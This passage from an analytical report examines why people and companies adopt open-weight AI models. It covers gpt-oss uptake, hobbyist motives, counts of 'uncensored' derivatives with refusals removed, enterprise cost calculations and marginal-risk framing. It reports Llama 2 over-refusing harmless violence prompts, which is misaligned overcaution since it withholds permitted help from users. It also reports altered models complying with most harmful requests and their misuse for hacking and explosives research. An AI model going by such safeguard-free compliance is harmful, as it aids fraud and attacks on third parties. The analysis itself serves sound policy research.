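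American origin can't be enough by itself, though. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, had only 14.8 million downloads for all its models between August 2025 and late March 2026, and IBM had 8.6 million. A famous name can't be enough either. Nvidia's smaller Nemotron Nano 3, with 30 billion parameters, scored only 2.07 after 60 days. It had a lower score than the Super and fewer downloads (3 million compared with 5.2 million), although smaller models usually get more downloads.

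Nemotron 3 Super shows that a model could come close to gpt-oss's early adoption without OpenAI's name. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards, because adoption data don't include how often each model refuses harmful and harmless requests. Nemotron also came out about seven months after gpt-oss, when the market was larger, so gpt-oss's early scores are slightly more impressive than Nemotron's.

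At most, gpt-oss shows that extensive refusal training doesn't have to prevent wide adoption. Early users complained about the refusals, and OpenAI advertised its safety work in the launch announcement, but people had downloaded the two models more than 100 million times by May 2026.

A defender of that claim could reply that gpt-oss would have been more popular with fewer refusals, and the download figures can't rule this out. They also include downloads by people who wanted the original weights so they could remove the refusals, and by people who used the models for programming or mathematics and rarely encountered a refusal.

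The safeguards may also have helped adoption. OpenAI told developers they would get the same safety standards as with its recent closed models, which might reassure a company whose lawyers have to approve a new model. But OpenAI didn't say that any of its early partners had chosen gpt-oss for its refusals. Those partners, which included the French telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, explored running the models on their own premises for data security and fine-tuning them on specialised data. Any open-weight model would have let them keep data on site, even one with no safeguards.

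Hardware fit, reasoning ability and American origin explain most of the uptake better than the safeguards do. The Apache 2.0 licence probably helped gpt-oss compete with Llama, whose licence has more conditions, but not with Qwen, which often has the same licence. The OpenAI name presumably led many people to try the models in the first week. Because all of these advantages came with the safeguards, we can't tell from this case how much any one of them contributed.

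### gpt-oss in late 2026

The larger model was still in heavy use a year after its release. In July 2026 it processed 36% as many tokens a day on OpenRouter as Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer closed model, according to Tunguz (2026). He attributes this to the market splitting by cost, speed and accuracy, which lets an older model keep customers who mainly want low prices. OpenAI also still used gpt-oss-120b as a standard workload, and in August it measured the performance of its own new chip with the model (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

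OpenAI has adapted gpt-oss into a guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, but has been slower to replace the original. Its list of releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no new general-purpose open-weight model.

gpt-oss-120b is no longer the most capable American open-weight model. Meta now claims that Muse Spark Open is, but its 816 billion parameters would take up more than 400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. It can't fit in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte processor, so it doesn't replace gpt-oss for the users whom OpenAI's small, compressed models suited best.

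## Hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA and the demand for models that refuse less

Companies seldom explain publicly why they chose a model, but hobbyists often argue about their choices, many of them on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. The forum is named after Meta's Llama, but members discuss any open-weight model. Some say outright that they want models that refuse less, which is more direct evidence than download counts of whether safeguards affect the choice.

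Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, dated between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. To choose what to read closely, they used software to group the posts into 56 topics, picked the 23 most relevant, and drew their sample from the posts with the most comments. They used 55 posts to study what members meant by openness and why they adopted open models, and another 79 to study what members built. One researcher labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team.

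This method is good for finding which reasons people give, but less good for measuring how common each reason is. The busiest threads tend to be the contentious ones, and a second person might have labelled the comments differently. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. Reddit's users skew young and male. The data end ten days after DeepSeek released R1, months before the complaints about gpt-oss.

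### Why members run their own models

These are the themes closest to a reason for choosing an open model, with the number of times the researcher applied each label:

| Theme | Count | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | Building a tool, or learning how models work |
| Cost | 144 | Whether running a model at home saves money |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping code, documents or patient data at home |
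| Role-play | 42 | Whether playing out stories with a model is worthwhile |
| Censorship | 34 | Models shouldn't refuse |
| Reliability and transparency | 28 | Updates to a hosted model broke someone's work |
| Independence | 28 | Avoiding reliance on one company |
| Offline use | 18 | Getting answers without an internet connection |

Censorship and role-play account for 76 of the 1,257 labels (6%) in the part of the study about openness and adoption. That suggests refusals were a minor topic even among people unusually likely to care about them. But members may mention a topic often without basing their choice on it. A label also covers comments on both sides, and some role-play comments came from people who disliked role-play with a model.

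Privacy mattered most to members who handled sensitive data. One worked on a tool that lets therapy patients talk to a model between sessions and wanted those conversations to stay on local machines. Another found it easier to run a model locally than to arrange the contract that American health privacy rules would otherwise require.

Members also wanted a model that stayed the same. An early ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI's updates had broken working prompts "countless times". A downloaded model changes only when the user changes it, so its original developer cannot repair the safeguards in that copy.

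Members objected to filters both on principle and for practical reasons. They called the safety filters on closed models "paternalistic" and wanted to decide for themselves what a model should write. One compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some used uncensored derivatives to write horror stories. Others used them for erotic role-play, which they defended as a harmless outlet and a safer alternative to ordinary pornography.

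Few of these comments show someone rejecting a particular model because of its refusals. The closest example is a thread about the next version of Google's Gemma, in which members asked for looser content filters, along with support for more languages and user-defined personas. Presumably many of them were already using Gemma despite its refusals.

### Difficult set-up and two estimates of cost

Members were frank about the drawbacks of open models. Installing one often meant working through scattered code repositories and typing commands into a terminal. One person asked why it should be harder than running Firefox. Others found open models weaker than closed ones, especially in smaller languages. A Finnish speaker knew of only one open model that was good at Finnish, and it had more than 300 billion parameters.

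Two members compared the cost of running a model at home with the cost of using a hosted one, and reached opposite conclusions. The first had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, or a quarter of a cent per million, and estimated that the cheapest hosting service would have charged $400, or 5 cents per million. The second calculated that a laptop with Apple's M4 chip would have to run a small model non-stop for six years before it cost less than renting a model from OpenAI.

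Both figures can be right, because the first leaves out the cost of the hardware and the second includes all of it. Someone who already owns a powerful gaming graphics card pays only for electricity. Someone who buys a machine for, say, $2,000 would need to process about 42 billion tokens to recover that money at the first member's rate of savings, far more than anyone gets through by chatting. Large batch jobs also use hardware more efficiently than a single conversation does.

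Across the forum, comments that large companies can run models more cheaply outnumbered comments that local use is free by 54 to 27. Low cost is therefore a good reason to experiment on hardware one already owns, but not to buy hardware. Many members used both local and hosted models, keeping sensitive material on their own machines and asking ChatGPT when they wanted a quick answer.

### Role-play on OpenRouter

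Role-play looks much more important in usage data than on the forum. Aubakirova and colleagues found that it made up about 52% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, compared with 15 to 20% for programming. They suggest that open models have an advantage in role-play because content filters often constrain them less.

The data fit that explanation but don't test it. The researchers saw no prompts or answers, so they couldn't count refusals. They relied on labels that Google's text classifier had given to about 0.25% of requests, from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Role-play was also a broad category. Across open and closed models together, about 58% of it fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If open models had the same mix, adult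 content would be about 8% of their tokens.

Refusals can disrupt fiction even when it isn't sexual. With Meta's system prompt, Llama 2 refused nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts about violence. Fantasy adventures are likely to contain a lot of violence, so a player who meets such refusals has a reason to change models.

But closed models still handled about 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from roughly 70% in May. For many people, closed models evidently didn't refuse often enough to spoil the story. Price may explain part of the shift to open models, since role-play was one of the cheaper uses of OpenRouter and long conversations consume many tokens.

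This role-play didn't depend on uncensored derivatives either. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025, so almost all the role-play there must have used models that still had whatever refusals their developers had given them. At most, the OpenRouter data suggest that people prefer models that refuse fiction less often, and they don't show a preference for models that refuse nothing.

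The 52% figure is also out of date. Agents now account for most of OpenRouter's tokens, so role-play's share has almost certainly fallen.

### Four counts of uncensored derivatives

People who want a model that never refuses can download one that someone else has modified to remove refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says only that there are "numerous" such models. Several groups have tried to count them, with very different results.

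Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise models that refuse less and found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, and many of these held compressed copies of the same model. One search term was "roleplay", so the count will include some models that were trained to stay in character but did not have their refusals removed.

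*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed versions of them between January 2024 and early March 2026. Merged models and harmful datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories. An AI model sorted the search results, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 models without proper safeguards, including compressed and merged ones. They started with a small set of known cases and used software to trace related models and datasets. Their count includes models that never had safeguards, such as the base version of Mistral 7B, which alone had over 19 million downloads.

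NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The count included only models altered by one recent method.

| Source | Count | Up to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories that match certain words, including copies |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some base models |
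| 10a Labs | 3,471 | March 2026 | Original altered models, without copies |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models altered by one method |

The most useful figure for how many distinct models people have altered is 3,471. The larger figures better indicate how easy such models are to find.

The tenfold increase NPR reported is partly because models with their refusals removed became easier to make. Removing refusals used to take some expertise, but by late 2025 free software had made it easy. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new original models of this kind a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The number published could have risen even if demand had not.

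Software built on these models gives a better idea of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Developers were publishing about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up sharply in mid-2025, before the surge in new models, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. Some people will also pay for uncensored models. One company commissioned one from a well-known hobbyist and charges for access, with a more expensive version for role-play.

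These models refuse much less, though not always as little as their names suggest. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 ordinary ones with 50 prompts, nearly all of them plain requests for something harmful. The altered models complied with 80% on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance.

### A small share of downloads

Uncensored derivatives account for little of the measured use of open models. All the repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads combined, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put the smaller Qwen2.5 models at more than 750 million downloads in 2025 alone.

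According to a ranking in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, Chinese developers' models were downloaded 2.7 billion times in 2025, or 44.2% of the total for popular new models. That implies a total of about 6.1 billion downloads, of which 43.1 million would be roughly 0.7%.

The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they cover different periods and kinds of model, and about a tenth of Sokhansanj's repositories had no download data. Automated tests inflate the count for ordinary models, and few programmers would test their software with an uncensored one, so uncensored models probably have a higher share among human users. Still, their true share would have to be more than ten times the estimate for them to make up a tenth of downloads.

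NPR's figure of 6,000 uncensored models is only 0.2% of the nearly 3 million models that Hugging Face lists. Uncensored models are a somewhat larger share of derivatives, at roughly 3% for Qwen in early March 2026. 10a Labs' percentages imply that about 3,750 uncensored repositories had been built on Qwen by then. The total number of Qwen derivatives was about 123,000, estimated by subtracting the growth since March from Hugging Face's August count, which Constellation Research quotes.

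Most of the repositories also get very few downloads. Twenty accounts received 85.8% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data, and compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. These counts leave out copies that people get from other sites or pass on privately. They also don't measure use, since a person may download a model once and use it every day for a year.

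### Strict models are popular with people who remove refusals

Hobbyists seem to uncensor strict model families rather than avoid them. In Sokhansanj's test, unaltered Qwen models complied with even fewer harmful requests than Llama did, yet Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Some of the most compliant altered models in the test were also Qwen models.

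10a Labs found a similar shift towards Chinese models, mostly Qwen, and concluded that people alter Qwen mainly because so many people use it. These users start with a capable, familiar model and deal with its refusals afterwards. For them, refusal training is an inconvenience that someone else has usually already removed.

Microsoft's Phi models may be an exception. Their share of uncensored repositories fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, and Sokhansanj suspects that their specialised training makes the safeguards harder to remove. He didn't test this, and a general loss of interest in Phi would also lower the share.

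### Fiction, research and crime

Unrestricted models have ordinary uses. The head of an AI security company told NPR that these models could help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher told NPR that police might use one to simulate an attack. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. It isn't obvious why anyone would need an uncensored model to process documents, but some developers may want to avoid false refusals, and others may have used the model that was easiest to install.

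Critics of safeguards also make arguments that don't depend on these uses. A programmer who wrote software for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, which he finds intellectually stifling. He also fears that powerful people will keep unrestricted models for themselves if nobody else can have them. Members of r/LocalLLaMA argue that criminals will exist whatever models are available, and that a ban would push people towards less trustworthy sources of files.

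There is also clear evidence of misuse. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services that ran on models without safeguards, including some that offered hacking help or malicious code. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Some of the erotic role-play they found sexualised children. They also found 32 listings about such models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building.

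The share of use counted as malicious depends heavily on definitions. 10a Labs classed 25% of its applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, with no category for harmless ones. Its malicious category includes content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe legal erotica. Along with hacking and malicious code, Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, though many forum members would call these fiction. Neither study can show what most users do, because people who run a model at home leave no record of their conversations.

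The argument about paternalism is strongest where only the user is affected, as with an adult who wants a gruesome story, and much weaker for fraud or explosives, because the likely victims never agreed to the risk. A model could write the story and still refuse to help with the crime, but most uncensored derivatives don't make that distinction. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as designing a phishing message, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

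A person who downloads one of these models for horror fiction therefore also gets a model that will help with fraud, and adds to the demand that keeps such models easy to find. How much damage others can do with it depends on what the original model could do. Developers can't stop people from removing refusals, but they could give fiction writers less reason to look for a model without any. GPT-4's results on XSTest suggest that developers could do this without making their models much less safe.

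## Companies: cost, control and the choice between open and closed models

The surveys and spending data mostly suggest that companies choose models based on ability, price and control over data rather than safeguards, even though a company has more to lose from a harmful answer than someone running a model at home. Customers and regulators may hold the company responsible. Many companies worry about security and add their own filters, but that is different from caring how often a model refuses.

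A company normally starts by asking whether an open model can do the job. If so, it decides whether to run the model itself or pay for hosted access, and then which model to use.

### Whether an open model is good enough

A cheap model can cost more overall if employees have to fix its mistakes. Amazon's tests of Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026, can be used to estimate when that happens. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo succeeded 65.4% of the time on a set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, at an average cost of $1.41 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 85.3% of the time. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, so Opus 5.5 cost about $14 per task.

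Suppose that each failure costs the company H dollars in staff time to find and fix. The expected cost per task is then

Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346H

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147H

The two costs are equal when H is about $64. Ergo is cheaper if an engineer can usually fix a failure in 15 minutes, and Opus 5.5 is cheaper if it takes half a day.

Another company's success rates will differ from Amazon's, so it needs to test the models on its own work. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to many models. Its guide, *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs*, recommends sending copies of some real requests to the new model while the old one keeps serving users. It also advises comparing quality before cost, because teams tend to end the discussion early when they see a large saving.

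Changing the model takes one line of code, but the rest of the software may stop working properly. Prompts written for one model can do worse on another, even if that model has better benchmark scores. Model families also use different formats for calling outside tools, and a mismatch can turn a tool call into ordinary text without producing an error.

### Running the model or paying for access

The simplest way to compare the costs is to work out how much text a company must process before its own hardware pays for itself:

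V = F / (p − c)

V is the break-even volume in millions of tokens a month. F is the monthly fixed cost of self-hosting, p is the closed model's price per million tokens, and c is the running cost of self-hosting per million tokens.

Providers charge more for output than for input, so p depends on the mix. Vercel lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If 90% of a company's tokens are input,

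p = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = $7.00

Assume that the company can rent a server with one 80-gigabyte processor, enough for gpt-oss-120b, for $2,000 a month, and that each million tokens costs another 2 cents to process. Both figures are illustrative, and real rental prices vary. Then

V = 2,000 / (7.00 − 0.02) ≈ 287 million tokens a month

That is about 9.6 million tokens a day, which a busy customer service system could reach. But a company that is happy with an open model could also buy hosted access to one, for much less than Opus 5 costs. The same formula works if p is the price of that access:

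| Hosted alternative | Price p | Daily break-even, server only | Daily break-even with $10,000 a month for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $7.00 | 9.6 million tokens | 57 million tokens |
| Ergo, hosted by Amazon | $1.20 | 56 million tokens | 339 million tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.09 | 952 million tokens | 5.7 billion tokens |

The last column adds part of an engineer's salary to F, which people often leave out. Vercel puts the break-even point at 2 to 5 million tokens a day against leading closed models and more than 50 million against hosted open ones. These estimates are close to or below the server-only column, so they probably leave out most of the staff cost.

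Idle hardware raises the real cost further. In one benchmark that Vercel cites, a popular program for serving models processed 12,553 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 1.08 billion a day. At that speed, the server would have to be busy 88% of the time to match the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and few companies have that much traffic overnight. The formula also treats F as constant, although a company that outgrows one server has to rent another.

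List prices make self-hosting look better than it is, because providers give discounts on text that a model has recently processed. OpenRouter found that ordinary input tokens cost nearly eight times as much as these cached ones. If 80% of the company's input qualified for that discount, its price for Opus 5 would drop from $7 to $3.85, and the break-even volume would rise to about 17 million tokens a day. The average price per token on OpenRouter also fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, so a company that buys hardware to avoid today's price may regret it within a year.

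For most companies, then, control over data is a better reason to self-host than cost, which some hobbyists also found to be a poor reason on a smaller scale. Gupta argues in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses accept the higher cost of running Ergo themselves to keep control of their data. GitHub's *Open source AI is already finding its way into production* describes a company that wanted a model to translate plain English into its own query language without letting a third party handle the data. The consultant it hired fine-tuned a Mistral model because general models had been trained on very few examples of the language.

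### The estimate of $24.8 billion in missed savings

Companies that prefer hosted access can still choose between open and closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) argue that these companies use open models much less than price and performance would justify. The researchers combined benchmark scores with daily price and usage data they collected from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

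Open models processed about 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. They cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Competition between hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, whereas only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

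To check whether price and ability could explain the low use of open models, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to data for July 2025:

log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ (benchmark scores) + β₃ (open) + error

Nagle and Yue estimated how much less people used open models than closed ones with similar prices and benchmark scores. The coefficient, β₃, was between about −1.0 and −2.1, depending on which benchmarks and other terms they included. Open models therefore had about 63% to 88% less usage (e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12). The result was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, and they present it as a correlation, not as proof that openness puts buyers off.

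They then simulated what would happen if buyers switched. For each closed model and each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given benchmark. Qwen3 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. People still used GPT-4.1 far more. Moving all the usage of such closed models to the better open ones cut total spending by between 57.4% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Applied to the whole market, that gives

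$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion a year

The market figure is the least reliable part of the savings estimate. Nagle and Yue started from an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth, which implies that spending was three times as high in the second half. Two other methods gave larger markets, and the estimated savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. All the estimates assume that OpenRouter, which handled about 1% of the market at most, is typical of the rest.

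The savings per customer are uncertain too. A model that scores higher on science questions may be worse at drafting contracts. The calculation also compares prices per token, but some models need more tokens for the same job, as the Korean price comparison suggested. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers could save part of this money by moving to newer, cheaper closed models.

They also describe the estimate as the value buyers place on everything that price and benchmarks leave out. The $24.8 billion is therefore a missed saving only to the extent that the extra money buys nothing useful.

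### What the extra money buys

Nagle and Yue list several possible explanations but can't say how much each contributes. Some are real advantages of closed models, which may invent fewer facts or be safer in ways that benchmarks miss. A large supplier also gives the customer someone to hold legally responsible. Nagle and Yue also met people who mistakenly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions sent to a Chinese model running on the company's own servers.

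Switching costs are a plausible explanation, but only a partial one. Customers of Vercel's gateway can change models with very little work. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that three-quarters of teams with substantial traffic changed at least a tenth of their model mix in July. Anthropic still received 65.1% of the spending for 29.8% of the tokens, at an average price per token 4.4 times that of other developers. Many customers evidently thought its models were worth the premium, at least for some tasks.

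Safeguards may account for part of that premium. A customer who moves to an open model loses the content moderation that usually comes with a closed one. Vercel says the usual replacement is a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, and warns that its own gateway doesn't include one. The customer then has to choose the guard model, run it, and deal with its false alarms. For a small company with no security team, paying more for a closed model could be easier.

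This is probably the clearest way safeguards could influence a company's choice between open and closed models, though no one seems to have measured how often it does. It involves safeguards around the model, so it gives a developer of open weights little commercial reason to train in more refusals. Publishing a good guard model with the weights would do more to close this gap than more refusals would.

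### What companies say in surveys

Surveys should reveal motives that usage data can't, but the main surveys asked different groups different questions. GitHub surveyed 2,000 people on company software teams in the United States, Germany, India and Brazil. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, a joint project with the Mozilla Foundation and another charity, covers a wider range of countries. The investment firm a16z surveyed executives at very large companies, and Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report the results in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*.

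| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Main result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 2,000 people on software teams | Ever trying open-source AI models | Nearly all had | Sells tools to developers and hosts open-source code |
| McKinsey and Mozilla, 2025 | Over 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries | Use, benefits and risks of open-source AI | 63% worked for organisations that used an open model | Mozilla campaigns for open source; McKinsey sells advice |
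| a16z, January 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue | Suppliers, spending and preferences | Over a third preferred closed models | Invests in OpenAI |

These results are compatible. A company can try an open model, use it for one task, and still prefer closed models in general. GitHub also didn't limit its question to generative AI, so a team that had once used an older kind of machine learning could answer yes. The a16z respondents were not a random sample, and large companies can more easily afford closed models. a16z has also invested in OpenRouter, which benefits when customers use many models, so its interests are mixed.

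Mozilla's 2026 report on open-source AI is less useful here because its prominent figures describe usage, not motives. It puts open models at 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. These figures match Nagle and Yue's for summer 2025 and were out of date by mid-2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that open models had 29% of the tokens on the company's gateway in June.

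Of McKinsey's respondents, 60% said open-source AI was cheaper to set up, while 48% said closed tools delivered value sooner. The a16z executives said the total costs of open and closed models were converging. This is consistent with the large gap in price per token, because total cost also includes staff.

In the McKinsey survey, 62% of respondents were concerned about cybersecurity, 54% about regulatory compliance and 50% about infringement of intellectual property. The published wording refers to "AI tools", so some respondents may have been thinking of closed tools as well. The a16z executives gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models, which surprised Wang and colleagues, because keeping data in-house is a standard argument for open ones. Both positions make sense, since a company with a strong technical team may trust its own servers most, while one without such a team may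 be safer with a contract from OpenAI or Anthropic.

None of these concerns is about refusals. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon can still leak customer records, break a privacy law or reproduce copyrighted text. McKinsey found that organisations were adding guardrails to limit what models do, along with tighter security and outside evaluations. Such guardrails often enforce rules that no model developer would know about. For example, a bank might block its chatbot from recommending particular shares, although the developer of a general-purpose model would have no reason to do so.

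A company that builds its own guardrails has less reason to care about a model's trained refusals, and may even prefer fewer, so that only its own rules apply. It still has reason to care about agent hijacking, because filters don't catch every planted instruction. The findings that GitHub, McKinsey and a16z emphasise don't show whether buyers compared models on refusals or resistance to hijacking.

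### Sending different tasks to different models

Open models' share of usage has grown a great deal since Nagle and Yue collected their data. OpenRouter found that open models processed 31% of its tokens in the week of 1 December 2025, when the most-used model was Grok 4.1 Fast, which is closed. Within a year open models were processing more than three-quarters of tokens, and their share of spending had risen from the 4% that Nagle and Yue measured to a little over a quarter.

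Vercel's gateway shows a similar change in a few months:

| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports the August figures. By October, open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Vercel's method for July counted only four developers as open, all Chinese, and left out Qwen and gpt-oss. It also valued every request at list price, which ignores discounts.

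OpenRouter attributes the change largely to open models becoming good enough to run agents. The average price paid by customers running agents fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in early November, partly because of discounts on cached text. The change was surprisingly fast if misconceptions and brand loyalty were the main obstacles in 2025. It fits better with the idea that benchmarks had overstated how well earlier open models did real work. But OpenRouter's traffic grew 25-fold in a year, so much of the shift may come from new customers and new uses rather than from companies that changed their minds.

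Many companies use both open and closed models and send each task to whichever suits it, a practice called routing. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies used or were testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. For coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money spent.

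Routing also explains the falling average price per token. The price fell 13.6% in July because customers sent more work to cheap models. Vercel calculated that it would have stayed about the same if they had kept June's mix of models. It fell another 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

Open models can process most tokens even if most companies don't use them. Only about one in eight enterprise teams on Vercel's gateway ran an open model in production, so a fairly small group of heavy users must account for much of the token volume. The gateway data also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

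Routing also makes safeguards harder to assess. A company that sends customer complaints to DeepSeek and legal questions to Claude may be using a different level of protection for each, or may have considered only price and accuracy.

### Chinese models, American models and Amazon's Ergo

Companies that use open models through an American supplier often choose Chinese ones. Databricks, an American data company, publishes an index of the models that thousands of businesses use through its gateway. The only open-weight developers the index lists separately are the Chinese companies Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu), DeepSeek and Moonshot, though Databricks also hosts Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss. Individual buyers say less about their reasons. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) reports that David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals,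 made Moonshot's Kimi K2 his main model for production work, and presents the switch as a sign that open models can replace closed ones at lower cost. Orange and Snowflake explored the American gpt-oss for data security and fine-tuning.

Amazon said it built Ergo partly because customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). It also says customers want to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Some buyers also worry that Chinese models could face restrictions beyond the existing government bans.

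Choosing Ergo over the best Chinese alternative seems to involve only a modest loss of ability on most tasks. Amazon compared it with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on twelve benchmarks. Ergo won on all three of Amazon's private ones, but Kimi won on eight of the nine public ones:

| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 |
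| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 |

The private tasks are harder to train on, but they come from Amazon's own businesses, so Amazon may have designed Ergo for similar work. On those tasks, Ergo cost about 10% less than Kimi and took two-thirds as long.

Ergo gives companies less practical control than the term "open weights" suggests. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and storing them at 8 bits each would take at least fourteen 80-gigabyte processors. At the $2,000 a month per processor assumed earlier, F would be $28,000. A company would then need to process about 790 million tokens a day before self-hosting cost less than Amazon's service, even with no staff costs. Amazon has also optimised the model for its own chips, so it may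 run more slowly on others.

Ergo's licence limits competition between hosts, and Nagle and Yue found that such competition is a major reason open models are cheap. Anyone can run, modify and share Ergo without a fee, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access, as The Rundown AI notes. Most businesses that want Ergo will therefore probably rent it from Amazon. They will have an American supplier and can take the weights elsewhere later, but until then they must trust Amazon with their data, much as customers of a closed model trust its developer.

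## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: what stronger open models mean for safety

Companies mostly leave governments to worry about what strangers might do with an open model, and that worry became more pressing in the summer of 2026. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking until then. A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was better still. American and British government testers examined what the two models could do and what they would refuse.

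### How to estimate marginal risk

Their results matter mainly for estimating marginal risk, the difference that a release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they aren't

Only one of these situations ever happens, so analysts have to estimate the difference in steps:

1. Name a specific threat. "AI-assisted hacking" is too vague to test, but testers can check whether a model would help a criminal of modest skill break into a small company's network.
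2. Estimate the existing risk. The same criminal can already use ordinary hacking tools, older open models and, to some extent, closed ones.
3. Count the existing defences, such as software updates, intrusion alarms and a closed developer's power to cancel an account.
4. Estimate what the new release adds despite those defences.

An open model may add to the risk of criminal hacking even if some closed model is better at hacking. The testers measured the hacking ability of leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to find the most that the models could do. A criminal who signs up for the public version has to get past those safeguards and may lose the account. An open model should therefore be compared with what the criminal could get from a closed model, which is hard to measure and probably well below that model's test score.

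A release can also add risk without making any new attack possible, if it makes an existing one cheaper or harder to trace.

### What open release offers and what it gives up

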